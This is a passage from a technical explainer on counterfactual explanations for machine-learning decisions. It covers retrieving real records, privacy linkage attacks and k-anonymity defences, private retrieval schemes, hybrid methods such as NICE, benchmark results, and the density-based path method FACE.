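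### What a real record guarantees

Zhu and colleagues prefer retrieval because they say its result is "always a realistic and interpretable instance", and Brughmans and colleagues call a retrieved record plausible by definition. But retrieval guarantees only that a record with these values is in the data. The record may contain errors, and it may not be a counterfactual.

That last problem arises from the filter. The formula that Zhu and colleagues give keeps records whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction for the applicant. It doesn't check what the model predicts for those records. Suppose the bank's data held two more customers. G = (3.5, 1) defaulted, but the model accepts her because she falls in the pocket. H = (4, 1) repaid, but the model refuses her. Each filter then returns a different record:

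| Records kept | Record returned | Distance from x | Model's decision | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class is "accept" | G | 0.5 | accept | defaulted |
| Recorded label is "repaid" | H | 1 | refuse | repaid |
| Both | C | 3 | accept | repaid |

The second row shows the rule of Zhu and colleagues. If the applicant raised her income to H's $40,000, the bank would refuse her again. G, which the What-If Tool would return, is a genuine counterfactual but relies on one of the model's mistakes. NICE requires both conditions and returns C, so the correctness filter here leads to a case six times as far from the applicant as G. Brughmans and colleagues also expect the filter to make an explanation more likely to hold for a different model.

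Like the connection test, the correctness filter relies on the recorded labels, so all three rules would return G if a clerk had entered her as a customer who repaid. A record can also be accurate but out of date. If C borrowed fifteen years ago, her $60,000 was worth more than the same sum today, and the bank may have had different lending rules.

Even a correct and recent record may be too unlike the applicant to help. Keane and Smyth give the example of an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The user is an 80 kg man who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app puts him over the limit. One past case under the limit is identical except that the drinking took an hour and a half. In another, a woman of the same weight drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach. The second case differs from his in four features, so he can't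 tell which of them mattered.

### How rarely two cases differ in one or two features

Keane and Smyth compared every pair of cases from different classes in 20 widely used datasets to see how often real data contain good counterfactuals, which they define as differing in only one or two features. In 19 of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs were good, and in the other, the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% were. In 15 of the datasets, more than 99% of the pairs differed in five or more features.

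These figures count pairs, but a person needs only one good counterfactual, so a low percentage of good pairs doesn't prove that most people lack one. One of the credit datasets has 653 cases and about 105,700 pairs with different outcomes. If only one in a thousand of those pairs were good, there would be about 106 good pairs. Each pair can serve both of its members, so they could cover up to 212 people, almost a third of the dataset.

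The count is also low because Keane and Smyth required exact matches. Two people will almost never match exactly on a feature that can take any value, such as income, where $30,000 and $30,001 count as different. They acknowledge that this is conservative and suggest treating values within about 1% as equal. On Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, almost no pairs are good under exact matching, but with a tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of cases have a good counterfactual. On a dataset about liver disorders, only 4% of cases have one with a tolerance of 0.025.

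Across five datasets, with tolerances of 1% to 2%, about 11% of cases on average had a good counterfactual. For the other 89%, retrieval would still return a record, but it would differ in at least three features. The share of cases measures the problem better than the number of pairs does, because it relates to the people who need explanations. Keane and Smyth responded by constructing new cases from the few good pairs.

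A tolerance can also hide the feature that matters. Suppose a rejected applicant earns $44,900, and the nearest accepted applicant earns $45,300 and has two more years in the job. The incomes are within 1% of each other, so the comparison treats them as equal and shows time in the job as the only difference. But time in the job didn't affect the model's decision here. It accepted the second applicant because her income is above $45,000.

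### What a record reveals about its owner

Showing one customer's record to another also exposes the first customer's private data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, warns that explanations by example can breach privacy when they reveal data points. A method that returns a customer's record therefore lacks an advantage that Brughmans and colleagues had claimed for counterfactuals, which is explaining a decision without disclosing private data. Five months after they made that claim, one of them, David Martens, co-wrote a paper on this danger, *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022), which describes the "explanation linkage attack".

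The attack depends on the difference between three kinds of attribute. Identifiers, such as names, point to one person, and the bank removes them. Quasi-identifiers, such as age, gender and city, are often public and can single someone out when combined. Sweeney estimated that zip code, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of US citizens. Private attributes, such as salary, are what an attacker wants to learn.

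Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, works through an example in which a bank refuses credit to a woman called Lisa. The bank's training data contain ten people, including these three:

| Name | Age | Gender | City | Salary | Relationship | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa (applicant) | 21 | F | Brussels | $50,000 | Single | Reject |
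| Fiona | 24 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Accept |
| Gina | 27 | F | Antwerp | $80,000 | Married | Accept |
| Ingrid | 26 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Reject |

Fiona is Lisa's nearest unlike neighbour. The bank tells Lisa that it would have approved her if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa applies these changes to her own details and gets a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. If she also has a public list, such as a voter register, she can see that only Fiona fits and learn Fiona's salary. She also learns that Fiona is single, as she is, because the explanation would have mentioned a difference in relationship status.

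Lisa came across Fiona by chance, but an attacker could target a particular person. If the bank explains decisions to anyone who applies, the attacker could submit an application with the target's age, gender and city and a salary low enough to be refused. The target's record would then have a good chance of being the nearest. Goethals sees the greatest risk where explanations go to outsiders like Lisa. The What-If Tool's users usually work with the training data already, so they learn little from a retrieved record that they couldn't look up.

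### Hiding one person among several

Goethals and her co-authors propose making each explanation k-anonymous, meaning its quasi-identifiers must fit at least k people in the training data. Their algorithm, CF-K, starts from the retrieved record and randomly picks one of its closest neighbours with the desired prediction. It widens the quasi-identifiers to cover both people, and repeats this until at least k people fit. It then tries small adjustments, and after several runs it keeps the best result.

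In the example, CF-K merges Fiona with Gina, so the age becomes a range, 24 to 27. Ingrid also fits this description, which makes the explanation 3-anonymous. The bank now tells Lisa that it would have approved her if she had been three to six years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $60,000.

With the other details fixed, the model accepts a woman of 24 or 25 but rejects one of 26 or 27, so only 50% of the combinations this advice covers lead to the desired decision. Goethals calls this share the explanation's pureness. The wider age range also makes the explanation vaguer. She measures this loss of precision by dividing the width of the range by the spread of ages in the data, which gives 3/47, or about 6%, and then averaging over the three quasi-identifiers, which gives about 2%.

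She tested CF-K on six datasets with k = 10 and compared it with Mondrian, an algorithm that anonymises the whole dataset before anyone retrieves a record from it:

| Dataset | People unique by quasi-identifiers | Information lost, CF-K | Information lost, Mondrian | Pureness, CF-K | Pureness, Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 3.2% | 0.6% | 16.0% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| CMC (contraception) | 4.4% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 93.2% | 69.2% |
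| German (credit) | 83.7% | 21.4% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Heart (disease) | 4.6% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital (costs) | 6.3% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 91.4% | 63.8% |
| Informs (income) | 76.2% | 10.0% | 36.3% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

CF-K lost less information on every dataset and was at least as pure. It has an easier task, because it only has to anonymise the records that the bank shows. It took between 4 and 32 seconds per explanation on average, far longer than plain retrieval. In five of the six datasets, explanations for the minority group lost more information, because fewer people share that group's characteristics, so the ranges have to be wider.

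*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a less favourable test, in which the output of several counterfactual methods was made 2-anonymous. In most cases this protected sensitive attributes better, but it greatly reduced the share of explanations that were still valid. The test left out CF-K because its code was not public. CF-K looks for ranges with high pureness, which may explain part of the difference.

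A k-anonymous explanation can still reveal a private attribute. CF-K widens only the quasi-identifiers, so Lisa still sees a salary of $60,000 and a relationship status of single. She knows only that these belong to one of three women, but two of them, Fiona and Ingrid, earn $60,000 and are single. If all three did, the group would not protect these attributes at all. Goethals notes this weakness and adds that an attacker might combine several explanations or use background knowledge. A stricter standard, l-diversity, requires at least l different private values in each group.

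### Hiding the applicant from the lender

*Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (Nomeir, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme that protects the applicant's privacy. It finds her nearest accepted record without revealing anything about her to the bank. This is useful if she wants to know what the bank requires before she hands over her data, for instance because she can apply only a limited number of times.

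It needs two servers that each hold a copy of the accepted records and don't communicate with each other. Take the records C = (6, 1) and D = (5, 4) and the applicant x = (3, 1). All arithmetic is modulo 73, so every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 73. (The modulus must be a prime above R²d, where R is the largest value a feature can take and d is the number of features. Here R²d is 6² × 2 = 72.)

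The applicant draws a random vector Z, say (10, 20). She sends x + Z = (13, 21) to the first server and x + 2Z = (23, 41) to the second. Since Z is equally likely to be any vector, neither query on its own tells a server anything about x. Each server computes the squared distance from every record to the query it received, and adds a random number that the two servers share, doubled on the second server. If that number is 5 for record C, the answers are

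$$7^2+20^2+5=454\equiv 16,\qquad 17^2+40^2+10=1899\equiv 1 \pmod{73}$$

Answer number n has the form

$$A_n\equiv\lVert C-x\rVert^2+n\,t+n^2\lVert Z\rVert^2 \pmod{73}$$

where t is an unknown that combines the random numbers with the record. The applicant knows that ‖Z‖² is 10² + 20² = 500. She subtracts 500 from the first answer and 2,000 from the second, which leaves 27 and 45 modulo 73. The difference between these is t = 18, so the squared distance to C is 27 − 18 = 9. The same steps give 13 for D, so C is nearest. In a second exchange, she downloads C's record without either server learning which record she took.

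The applicant's privacy is perfect as long as the servers don't pool their queries, but the other customers lose some of theirs. Ordinary retrieval would show her only one record, but here she also learns her distance to every accepted customer. If both features are whole numbers from 0 to 6, a squared distance of 9 means C must be at (6, 1), (0, 1) or (3, 4). With two features, three queries from points that don't lie on one line would locate every accepted record exactly. The bank can limit the number of queries, but it can't check whether they describe a real applicant because it can't read them.

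Nomeir and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this leakage. In one, the applicant learns only the differences between distances. In the other, the servers add a little noise to each distance, too little to change which record is nearest. On an artificial database of three records, the basic scheme revealed about 61% of the information in the records. Revealing only differences cut this to about 50%, and the strongest noise cut it to just over 41%.

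On ProPublica's reoffending data, the improvements nearly disappeared. The leakage was 1.51437 for the basic scheme, 1.51436 with differences and 1.51427 with noise. The test assumed that the database was one of 100,000 equally likely candidates, which capped the leakage at log₂₀₀₃(100,000), or about 1.51438. All three schemes therefore revealed almost everything about which candidate was the real database. With so few candidates, the test can't show how well the two improved schemes would protect a larger database.

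Later work lets the applicant add private conditions. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features* (2024) lets her keep some features fixed without telling the bank which ones. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) also lets her privately give more weight to features she is reluctant to change. A record must match the fixed features exactly, so there may be no suitable record. If the applicant x fixes her time in the job, C is still available, but if she fixes her income, no accepted record is left.

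With these options, the applicant and the servers exchange more data. In the basic scheme, they exchange 2d + 2M numbers for M accepted records with d features, or 20,040 for 10,000 records with 20 features. Meel and colleagues give two schemes for fixed features, both of which need three servers. One requires 9d + 9M numbers, or 90,180 in this example. The other requires 6d + 3M, or 30,120, but needs a much larger modulus, so each number takes more space. Adding secret weights to the first of these two schemes requires a fourth server and raises the total to 110,280.

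None of these schemes prevents a linkage attack, because the applicant still receives a real customer's record. A bank could avoid that by showing invented counterfactuals, or by replacing the records with a density model, as some path methods do. But invented counterfactuals can leak information too. Goethals points out that a method which starts from a real record may return it unchanged, or so slightly altered that an attacker can still guess the private values. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats counterfactuals as synthetic data and adapts existing attacks on synthetic datasets. These attacks try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and they also succeeded against counterfactuals. With plain retrieval, an attacker who recognises the person in an explanation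 doesn't need such an attack, because every record the bank shows comes from the training data.

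## Building a counterfactual from a real case's feature values

Showing a whole record also presents people with changes that make no difference to the decision. Brughmans and colleagues give an example from Adult, a census dataset on which models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicts that a divorced saleswoman of 52, who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains, does not. Her nearest unlike neighbour is 54, works 50 hours a week and has capital gains of $5,178. Retrieval would list all three differences, although the capital gains alone are enough to change the prediction. A record that differed only in capital gains would be clearer, but most datasets contain few such close matches.

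Some methods therefore copy only some of the neighbour's feature values into the person's profile. The result is a hybrid counterfactual, which mixes the person's own values with values from training examples. The main design choice is which values to copy. Keane and Smyth use pairs of past cases as a guide, while NICE tries the neighbour's values one at a time.

### Copying the difference between two past cases

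Keane and Smyth start from the few good counterfactuals in a dataset. Their program looks for pairs of cases that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features, treating values within 1% or 2% of each other as equal. Each pair gives two "explanation cases", because either member can stand for the person who wants an explanation. The program stores these explanation cases and notes which features match and which differ.

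Consider again the app that puts an 80 kg man over the alcohol limit for driving after six units in an hour on an empty stomach. Suppose that every stored case under the limit differs from his in three or more features. The program then takes these steps:

1. It finds the explanation case whose over-the-limit member is most like him. Suppose this pairs two 75 kg men who each drank five units on an empty stomach. One drank for an hour and was over the limit, and the other drank for two hours and was under it.
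2. It copies the differing value into his profile and leaves the rest alone. The two men differ only in drinking time, so the candidate is an 80 kg man who drank six units in two hours on an empty stomach.
3. It asks the model to classify this candidate. If the model puts him under the limit, the candidate is a counterfactual.
4. If not, it goes through the stored cases under the limit, starting with those most like him, and copies only the drinking time from each. From the woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach, for example, it takes only the three hours.
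5. It stops when the model's answer changes, and fails if it runs out of cases.

The program uses the pair to determine which features to change, and takes the new values from real cases. Keane and Smyth suggest running the fourth step even when the third succeeds, because it may find a counterfactual closer to the person.

They tested this on five datasets. In each of ten runs, they held out 10% of the cases as queries and built the pairs from the rest. Copying from the nearest pair raised the average share of cases with a good counterfactual from about 11% to just over 40%, and the adaptation in step four raised it to just under 94%. On a dataset of 6,400 wines, where only 6% of cases initially had a good counterfactual, 559 explanation cases covered almost 90%.

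The new counterfactuals were also fairly close to the queries. Keane and Smyth compared their distances with the average distance between a case and its naturally occurring good counterfactual. Counterfactuals from the copying step were about 1.2 times as far away, rising to about 1.55 on a liver disorders dataset, and those from the adaptation step were about 1.1 times as far. When the program kept the closer of the two results, the ratio fell below 1 on every dataset. The comparison involves different groups of cases, since the natural distances come only from the minority that have a good counterfactual. Those cases are likely to lie near the decision boundary, which probably makes the comparison harder for the new method.

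The 94% depends on the test conditions. The wine data have seven classes, and the program counts a candidate as valid if the model assigns it to any class other than the original. With two classes, only one other class would count. When Brughmans and colleagues ran their own version of the method on 40 two-class datasets, it found a counterfactual for 63% of inputs with a neural network and 48% with a random forest. Differences between the two versions of the code may explain some of the gap.

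### Drawing on more than one pair

The nearest pair may differ in the wrong features. If its two cases differ in drinking time, but the model's prediction for the person would change only with a different value for the meal, adjusting drinking time won't produce a counterfactual. Smyth and Keane therefore extended the method to use the k nearest explanation cases. The program uses the feature differences in each case to generate candidates, keeps those that change the model's prediction, and sorts them by closeness to the person.

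They also made the check stricter by requiring the candidate to reach the same class as the case that supplied the pattern. Suppose a bank's model can accept an applicant, refuse them or refer them to a loan officer, and the nearest pair consists of a refusal and an acceptance. Under the original rule, a refused applicant's candidate passes if the model refers it. Under the new rule, the model has to accept it.

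Smyth and Keane tried values of k from 1 to 100 on ten datasets, with a gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. With a large enough k, the method found a good counterfactual for more than 80% of queries on every dataset. On average, its coverage was almost twice that of the single-pair method with adaptation. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, the single-pair method probably covered not much more than half of the queries in this test, again well below 94%. Two likely reasons are the stricter check and their limit on the number of explanation cases, which was twice the number of queries.

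Larger values of k also brought the counterfactuals closer to their queries. Smyth and Keane divided each counterfactual's distance from its query by the distance between the two members of the pair behind it, and this ratio fell to about a third of its value under the simplest single-pair version. Getting the closest counterfactuals usually required a larger k than getting the best coverage, so it is worth searching further after finding a valid counterfactual. The counterfactuals also changed about three times as many different features as before, but this varied by dataset. More than 80% of the features appeared among the changes on the Abalone shellfish dataset, compared with only 25% on a credit dataset.

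### Swapping one value at a time

Both versions can fail because they allow changes to only two features (or three, in some of Smyth and Keane's tests). NICE, which has no such limit, retrieves the nearest unlike neighbour that the model classifies correctly and lists the features on which that neighbour and the applicant differ. Starting from the applicant's profile, it builds one candidate for each listed feature by copying in the neighbour's value for that feature alone. It keeps the candidate that scores highest on a reward function and removes the copied feature from the list. If the model puts this candidate in the other class, NICE returns it. Otherwise, it starts the next round from that candidate.

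The loop always finds a counterfactual if retrieval finds a neighbour to start from. Each round makes the profile match the neighbour in one more feature, so if no earlier round changes the decision, the last one reproduces the neighbour, which the model already puts in the other class. According to *counterfactuals*, if the applicant and the neighbour differ in d features, NICE tries at most d candidates in the first round, d − 1 in the second, and so on, for a total of at most (d² + d)/2. That is 6 candidates for three features and 210 for twenty.

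The guarantee also assumes that NICE may copy any feature. If a bank rules out changes to age, NICE can no longer turn the applicant fully into the neighbour, and the model may reject every profile NICE builds. *counterfactuals* suggests using only neighbours whose values fall within an acceptable range, but there may be no suitable neighbour.

Relying on a single neighbour can also produce a counterfactual that requires a larger change than necessary. In the two-feature loan data, the applicant x = (3, 1) and her nearest accepted record, C = (6, 1), differ only in income. NICE therefore has only one value to copy and returns C, which would require her to earn $60,000. The income of D = (5, 4) would have been enough, but NICE doesn't use D. *counterfactuals* proposes rerunning the loop with the second-nearest neighbour, then the third, and so on. On the loan data, the second run would start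 from D and return (5, 1).

### Three rewards and three answers

The choice of reward decides which candidate survives each round. Write f for the model's score, which runs from −1 to 1 and leads to acceptance above zero. Let ŷ be the applicant's predicted class, −1 for a refusal and 1 for an acceptance, x₀ the applicant, p the profile at the start of the round, and x a candidate. The three rewards are

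$$R_{\text{sparsity}}(x)=\hat y\,\bigl(f(p)-f(x)\bigr)$$

$$R_{\text{proximity}}(x)=\hat y\,\frac{f(p)-f(x)}{d(x_0,x)-d(x_0,p)}$$

$$R_{\text{plausibility}}(x)=\hat y\,\bigl(f(p)-f(x)\bigr)\bigl(E(p)-E(x)\bigr)$$

The sparsity reward is how far the swap moves the score towards the other class. The proximity reward divides this movement by the distance the swap adds. The plausibility reward multiplies the movement by the fall in E, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress records and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of record well, so a large error suggests that a profile is unlike the training data.

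Suppose another bank's model uses income in units of $10,000, years in the current job, and age. It refuses an applicant with an income of 3, one year in the job and an age of 22, giving her a score of −0.4. Her nearest unlike neighbour has an income of 5, 12 years in the job and an age of 41. In the training data, income has a range of 10, years in the job a range of 22, and age a range of 50. Let the applicant's reconstruction error be 0.10. The first round then looks like this:

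| Value copied | Score | Distance added | Reconstruction error | Sparsity reward | Proximity reward | Plausibility reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job, 12 | +0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.100 |
| Income, 5 | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.006 |
| Age, 41 | −0.3 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.26 | −0.015 |

With the sparsity reward, NICE copies the value for years in the job. The score rises above zero, so NICE stops and returns a counterfactual in which a 22-year-old has been in her job for 12 years, which would mean she started at age ten.

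The other two rewards are higher for income, but copying it leaves the score at −0.1, so NICE needs a second round. Suppose copying the 12 years in the job would now bring the score to 0.4 and the error to 0.30, while copying the age would bring them to 0.05 and 0.14. The proximity rewards are 1.0 for the years and 0.39 for the age, so the proximity version also ends with a 22-year-old with 12 years in the job, though with a higher income. The plausibility rewards are −0.09 for the years and −0.003 for the age, so the plausibility version copies the age.

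| Version of NICE | Income | Years in job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour returned whole | 5 | 12 | 41 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Sparsity | 3 | 12 | 22 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Proximity | 5 | 12 | 22 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Plausibility | 5 | 1 | 41 | 2 | 0.58 |

The proximity version gives the most distant of the three hybrids. It built the closest one in its first round but passed over it, because NICE checks for a change of class only in the candidate with the highest reward. The version of NICE in *counterfactuals* offers a fix, an option to return every accepted candidate from every round. The sparsity version can't make this mistake. If any single swap changes the decision, the swap with the highest score does too, so NICE finds it. But it may still miss two swaps that change the decision only together.

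The plausibility version gives the only believable hybrid here, a 41-year-old who started a new job a year ago, but the applicant would have to wait 19 years to reach that age. Its formula can also reward a swap that makes both the score and the reconstruction error worse. If a swap lowers the score by 0.2 and raises the error by 0.1, the two negative numbers multiply to a reward of +0.02, higher than that of any candidate in the first round. NICE will still find an answer, but this flaw can lead it to choose poor swaps along the way.

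### Real values in an impossible combination

The sparsity version builds its answer entirely from real people's values, but the combination matches no real person. The same error can occur with real datasets such as Adult, which records education both as a category and as a number. If the applicant and the neighbour have different levels of education, NICE can copy one of these features without the other, producing a counterfactual whose two education values contradict each other.

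When they explain the plausibility reward, Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid can have a higher reconstruction error than both of the real records it came from. They say this is the most likely outcome, because the hybrid is not a real observation.

Smyth and Keane disagree, writing in a footnote that the out-of-distribution metrics used on invented counterfactuals "are not germane" to methods that take every feature value from real cases. They instead measure plausibility by how close the counterfactual is to the query. But their definition of plausibility also covers combinations of values, and using real values ensures only that each one is possible by itself. Closeness to the query is a poor substitute for those metrics, because the tiny pocket in the first loan example is closer to the applicant than any record.

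Their method changes only features that also differ between the two people in the stored pair, who are real and otherwise similar. This is some evidence that such a change makes sense, but the two people only have to match each other, not the applicant. Suppose the nearest explanation case pairs two 35-year-olds on the same income, one with a year in the job and one with 12. Copying that difference to the 22-year-old applicant produces the same impossible person that NICE did. The nearest pair will often be closer to the applicant's age, but the method doesn't require this.

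In *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) introduced Native Guide, a method for sequences of measurements such as heartbeat traces, and ran out-of-distribution tests on it. Native Guide retrieves the nearest series that the model puts in another class. Using weights that show which parts of a series matter most to the model, it copies the most influential continuous stretch into the input and lengthens that stretch until the predicted class changes. At worst, it copies everything and returns the retrieved series. On light-absorption readings from coffee, the copied stretch covered the part of the spectrum that carries information about caffeine, which helps distinguish Arabica beans from Robusta.

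Delaney and colleagues compared Native Guide with the method of Wachter and colleagues by running four outlier detectors on both methods' counterfactuals for five datasets. Native Guide had the smaller share of outliers in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost one, so using real values seems to help. But on a simulated dataset, one detector still flagged half of Native Guide's counterfactuals, while another detector flagged none. Some of these flags may be false alarms, since the comparison does not include unaltered real series. Even so, the results give no reason to exempt Native Guide from outlier tests.

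Test results can also favour copying from real cases. Furman and colleagues included SACE, a case-based method they credit to Keane and Smyth, in their benchmark. They conclude that it stayed closest to the distribution of the data among the methods that explain one input at a time, although its counterfactuals were much farther from the inputs.

### How NICE compares with other methods

Brughmans and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 40 datasets, each with two classes and at least 500 records. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each dataset, drew 200 inputs from the test set, and ran every algorithm on each input, for a total of 160,000 attempted explanations.

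Four of the ten methods are versions of NICE, including the one that returns the neighbour unchanged. The What-If Tool's retrieval and Keane and Smyth's method also use neighbours. SEDC uses almost the same loop as NICE's sparsity version but replaces each value with the feature's average or most common value in the training data. DiCE and CFproto adjust the input step by step to minimise a loss, and CFproto's loss also draws the search towards the training data. GeCo uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidates and keeps the best ones.

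The table gives the share of inputs for which each algorithm found a counterfactual, the average time per explanation, and the average ranks for sparsity and proximity (1 is best). Figures before the slash are for the neural network, and those after it are for the random forest.

| Algorithm | Coverage (%) | Time | Sparsity rank | Proximity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, neighbour returned whole | 100 / 100 | 4 ms / 62 ms | 5.17 / 4.73 | 5.10 / 4.56 |
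| NICE, sparsity | 100 / 100 | 15 ms / 573 ms | 1.42 / 1.31 | 1.86 / 1.63 |
| NICE, proximity | 100 / 100 | 20 ms / 926 ms | 1.67 / 1.87 | 1.72 / 1.63 |
| NICE, plausibility | 100 / 100 | 81 ms / 2.1 s | 3.33 / 3.15 | 3.48 / 3.16 |
| What-If Tool | 100 / 100 | 6 ms / 95 ms | 5.33 / 4.87 | 5.34 / 4.88 |
| Keane and Smyth | 62.7 / 48.3 | 26 ms / 321 ms | 4.39 / 5.10 | 5.34 / 5.85 |
| SEDC | 78.4 / 72.0 | 46 ms / 1.5 s | 3.16 / 3.34 | 4.10 / 4.24 |
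| DiCE | 70.1 / 63.3 | 131 s / 2,017 s | 3.67 / 4.11 | 4.85 / 5.50 |
| CFproto | 76.7 / 68.2 | 19 s / 799 s | 5.35 / 5.51 | 4.08 / 4.52 |
| GeCo | 49.4 / 39.4 | 1.6 s / 6.5 s | 7.43 / 7.65 | 7.95 / 7.89 |

Only the algorithms that start from a whole neighbour found a counterfactual for every input. SEDC uses a very similar loop but doesn't start from a neighbour. It ends with a profile made up entirely of average and most common values, which the model always puts in the same class. SEDC can therefore always explain inputs from the other class, but it may fail on inputs from that same class. This would be enough for a bank that only has to explain refusals, if the model accepts the average profile.

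Copying values also fixed most of the problems with showing the whole neighbour. With the neural network, the sparsity version improved the average sparsity rank from 5.17 to 1.42, and the proximity version improved proximity by a similar amount. The difference in proximity between the two versions was not statistically significant, which suggests that cases like the worked example, where the proximity reward backfires, are uncommon or make little difference overall. However, whole neighbours scored best or joint best for plausibility.

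The ranks exaggerate NICE's lead over the algorithms with lower coverage. When an algorithm found no counterfactual for an input, Brughmans and colleagues gave it the worst rank for that input in every column. Keane and Smyth's method changes at most two features by design, yet its sparsity rank with the neural network is only 4.39. It ranked at or near the bottom on the 37% of inputs where it found nothing, so it must have ranked much better on the rest. DiCE's sparsity rank is affected in a similar way. Someone who needs an explanation for every decision would still want failures counted, but the ranks don't show how sparse or close the successful explanations were. They also give only the order of the algorithms, not the size of the differences between them.

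Brughmans and colleagues wanted NICE to be fast enough for settings such as Belgian customs, which handles about 9.5 declarations a second. If every declaration needed an explanation, a single processor would have about 105 milliseconds for each. All four versions of NICE meet this limit on average with the neural network, but with the random forest only the version that returns the whole neighbour does. In practice, customs officers would need explanations only for the declarations that the model flags.

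Explanations take longer with the random forest than with the neural network because each candidate requires a new prediction, and the forest predicts more slowly. On Adult, finding the nearest neighbour among about 39,000 records took 22 milliseconds with the neural network, and the whole sparsity version took 29. With the random forest, the times were 154 and 1,111 milliseconds. On a dataset with 168 features, the plausibility version took about 17 seconds per explanation with the forest.

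*counterfactuals* reports a separate comparison of NICE with the What-If Tool's retrieval and MOC, a genetic algorithm that searches for counterfactuals with many different trade-offs between closeness, sparsity and plausibility. The comparison used six datasets, with five models and ten inputs per dataset. Retrieval again changed the most features and gave the counterfactuals farthest from the input. NICE changed more features than MOC and gave counterfactuals farther from the input, but they were on average closer to the training data.

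That test used an extended NICE, which keeps swapping values until it has rebuilt the neighbour and returns the accepted candidates from all rounds. Later candidates have more changes and lie farther from the input, so the original NICE would probably have done better on sparsity and proximity. The extension is also slow with many features. With 100, it may have to evaluate 5,050 candidates for each of the three rewards, and it took about 17 times as long as MOC.

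## FACE: finding a path through the training data

The most believable hybrid in the last example was 41 years old, so the 22-year-old applicant could not match it for 19 years. Poyiadzi and colleagues designed FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) to avoid such advice. One of their examples is a severely disabled man who is denied life insurance and then told to do more sport.

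FACE chooses the target and the route together, by searching for a chain of training examples that runs through dense data.

### Four candidate counterfactuals

Poyiadzi and colleagues base their argument on a sketch of two-dimensional data in which four points, A to D, are all counterfactuals for the same input. Point A is the nearest, so minimising distance would select it. Point B lies farther past the decision boundary, so the model is more confident about it. But both are in sparse regions, where there are few precedents and classifiers tend to be less reliable. A person who moves to such a point might get the loan and then default.

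C and D avoid these faults because both lie in dense regions, well clear of the boundary. C is closer to the input, but Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer D because a continuous band of data connects it to the input, while a gap in the data separates C from the input. Their C has plenty of neighbours, unlike the isolated record C in the loan data.

The FACE paper concludes that a counterfactual should meet three requirements beyond having the right class. The point should be feasible, the path to it should be continuous and feasible, and the path should be fairly short and stay in dense regions of the data. Only the third requirement can be measured from data alone. Using it as a stand-in for the second assumes that people can move where many others already are, which a snapshot of records cannot confirm.

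### Pricing a path by the data along it

FACE compares routes by a number that is low when a route is short and passes through dense data. This measure comes from research on density-based distances, which *Estimating and Computing Density Based Distance Metrics* (Sajama and Orlitsky, 2005) applied to classification with few labeled examples and to interpolation between data points.

Let p(x) be the density of the data at x, and let γ be a path whose position at time t is γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1. Choose a function g that falls as density rises. The weighted length of the path is

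$$D_g(\gamma)=\int_0^1 g\bigl(p(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,\lvert\gamma'(t)\rvert\,dt$$

Here |γ′(t)| dt is the length of a tiny piece of the path, and g is the weight per unit of length at that point. If g were always 1, the integral would be the ordinary length. If g decreases as data density increases, a detour through dense data can have a smaller integral than a straight line through empty space.

A program can approximate the integral by cutting the path into segments, pricing each one at its midpoint, and adding up the results. The sum approaches the integral as the segments get shorter. FACE uses the gaps between training examples as its segments. The records become the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins two records x_i and x_j if they are no more than ε apart. The edge costs

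$$w_{ij}=g\!\left(p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\right)\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

This is a good approximation only for short edges. A long edge might cross empty space on both sides of a small cluster at its midpoint, and the formula would then weight the whole edge as if it ran through dense data.

### Three ways to estimate the density

The true density is unknown, so FACE offers three substitutes. The first is a kernel density estimate, which places a small smooth bump on every training example and adds up the bumps. Sajama and Orlitsky proved that shortest paths computed from such an estimate, on a suitable graph, approach the true density-based distance as the sample grows. But with many features, the estimate needs a lot of data. Bijral, Ratliff and Srebro (2012), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Density Based Distances*, give this as a reason to avoid explicit density estimates.

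The second substitute uses a k-nearest-neighbour graph, which links each record to the k records closest to it. Suppose the kth neighbour of a record is at distance R. A ball of that radius has volume η_d R^d, where d is the number of features and η_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions). It holds about k of the N records, so the density there is roughly k/(N η_d R^d). If the length of an edge stands in for R, the edge's cost becomes

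$$w_{ij}=g\!\left(\frac{k}{N\,\eta_d\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^{d}}\right)\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, give a weight of this form. They also warn against leaving out the weights. Edges in a k-nearest-neighbour graph are long where data are sparse, so the path with the fewest steps runs through sparse regions and may take large detours around dense ones.

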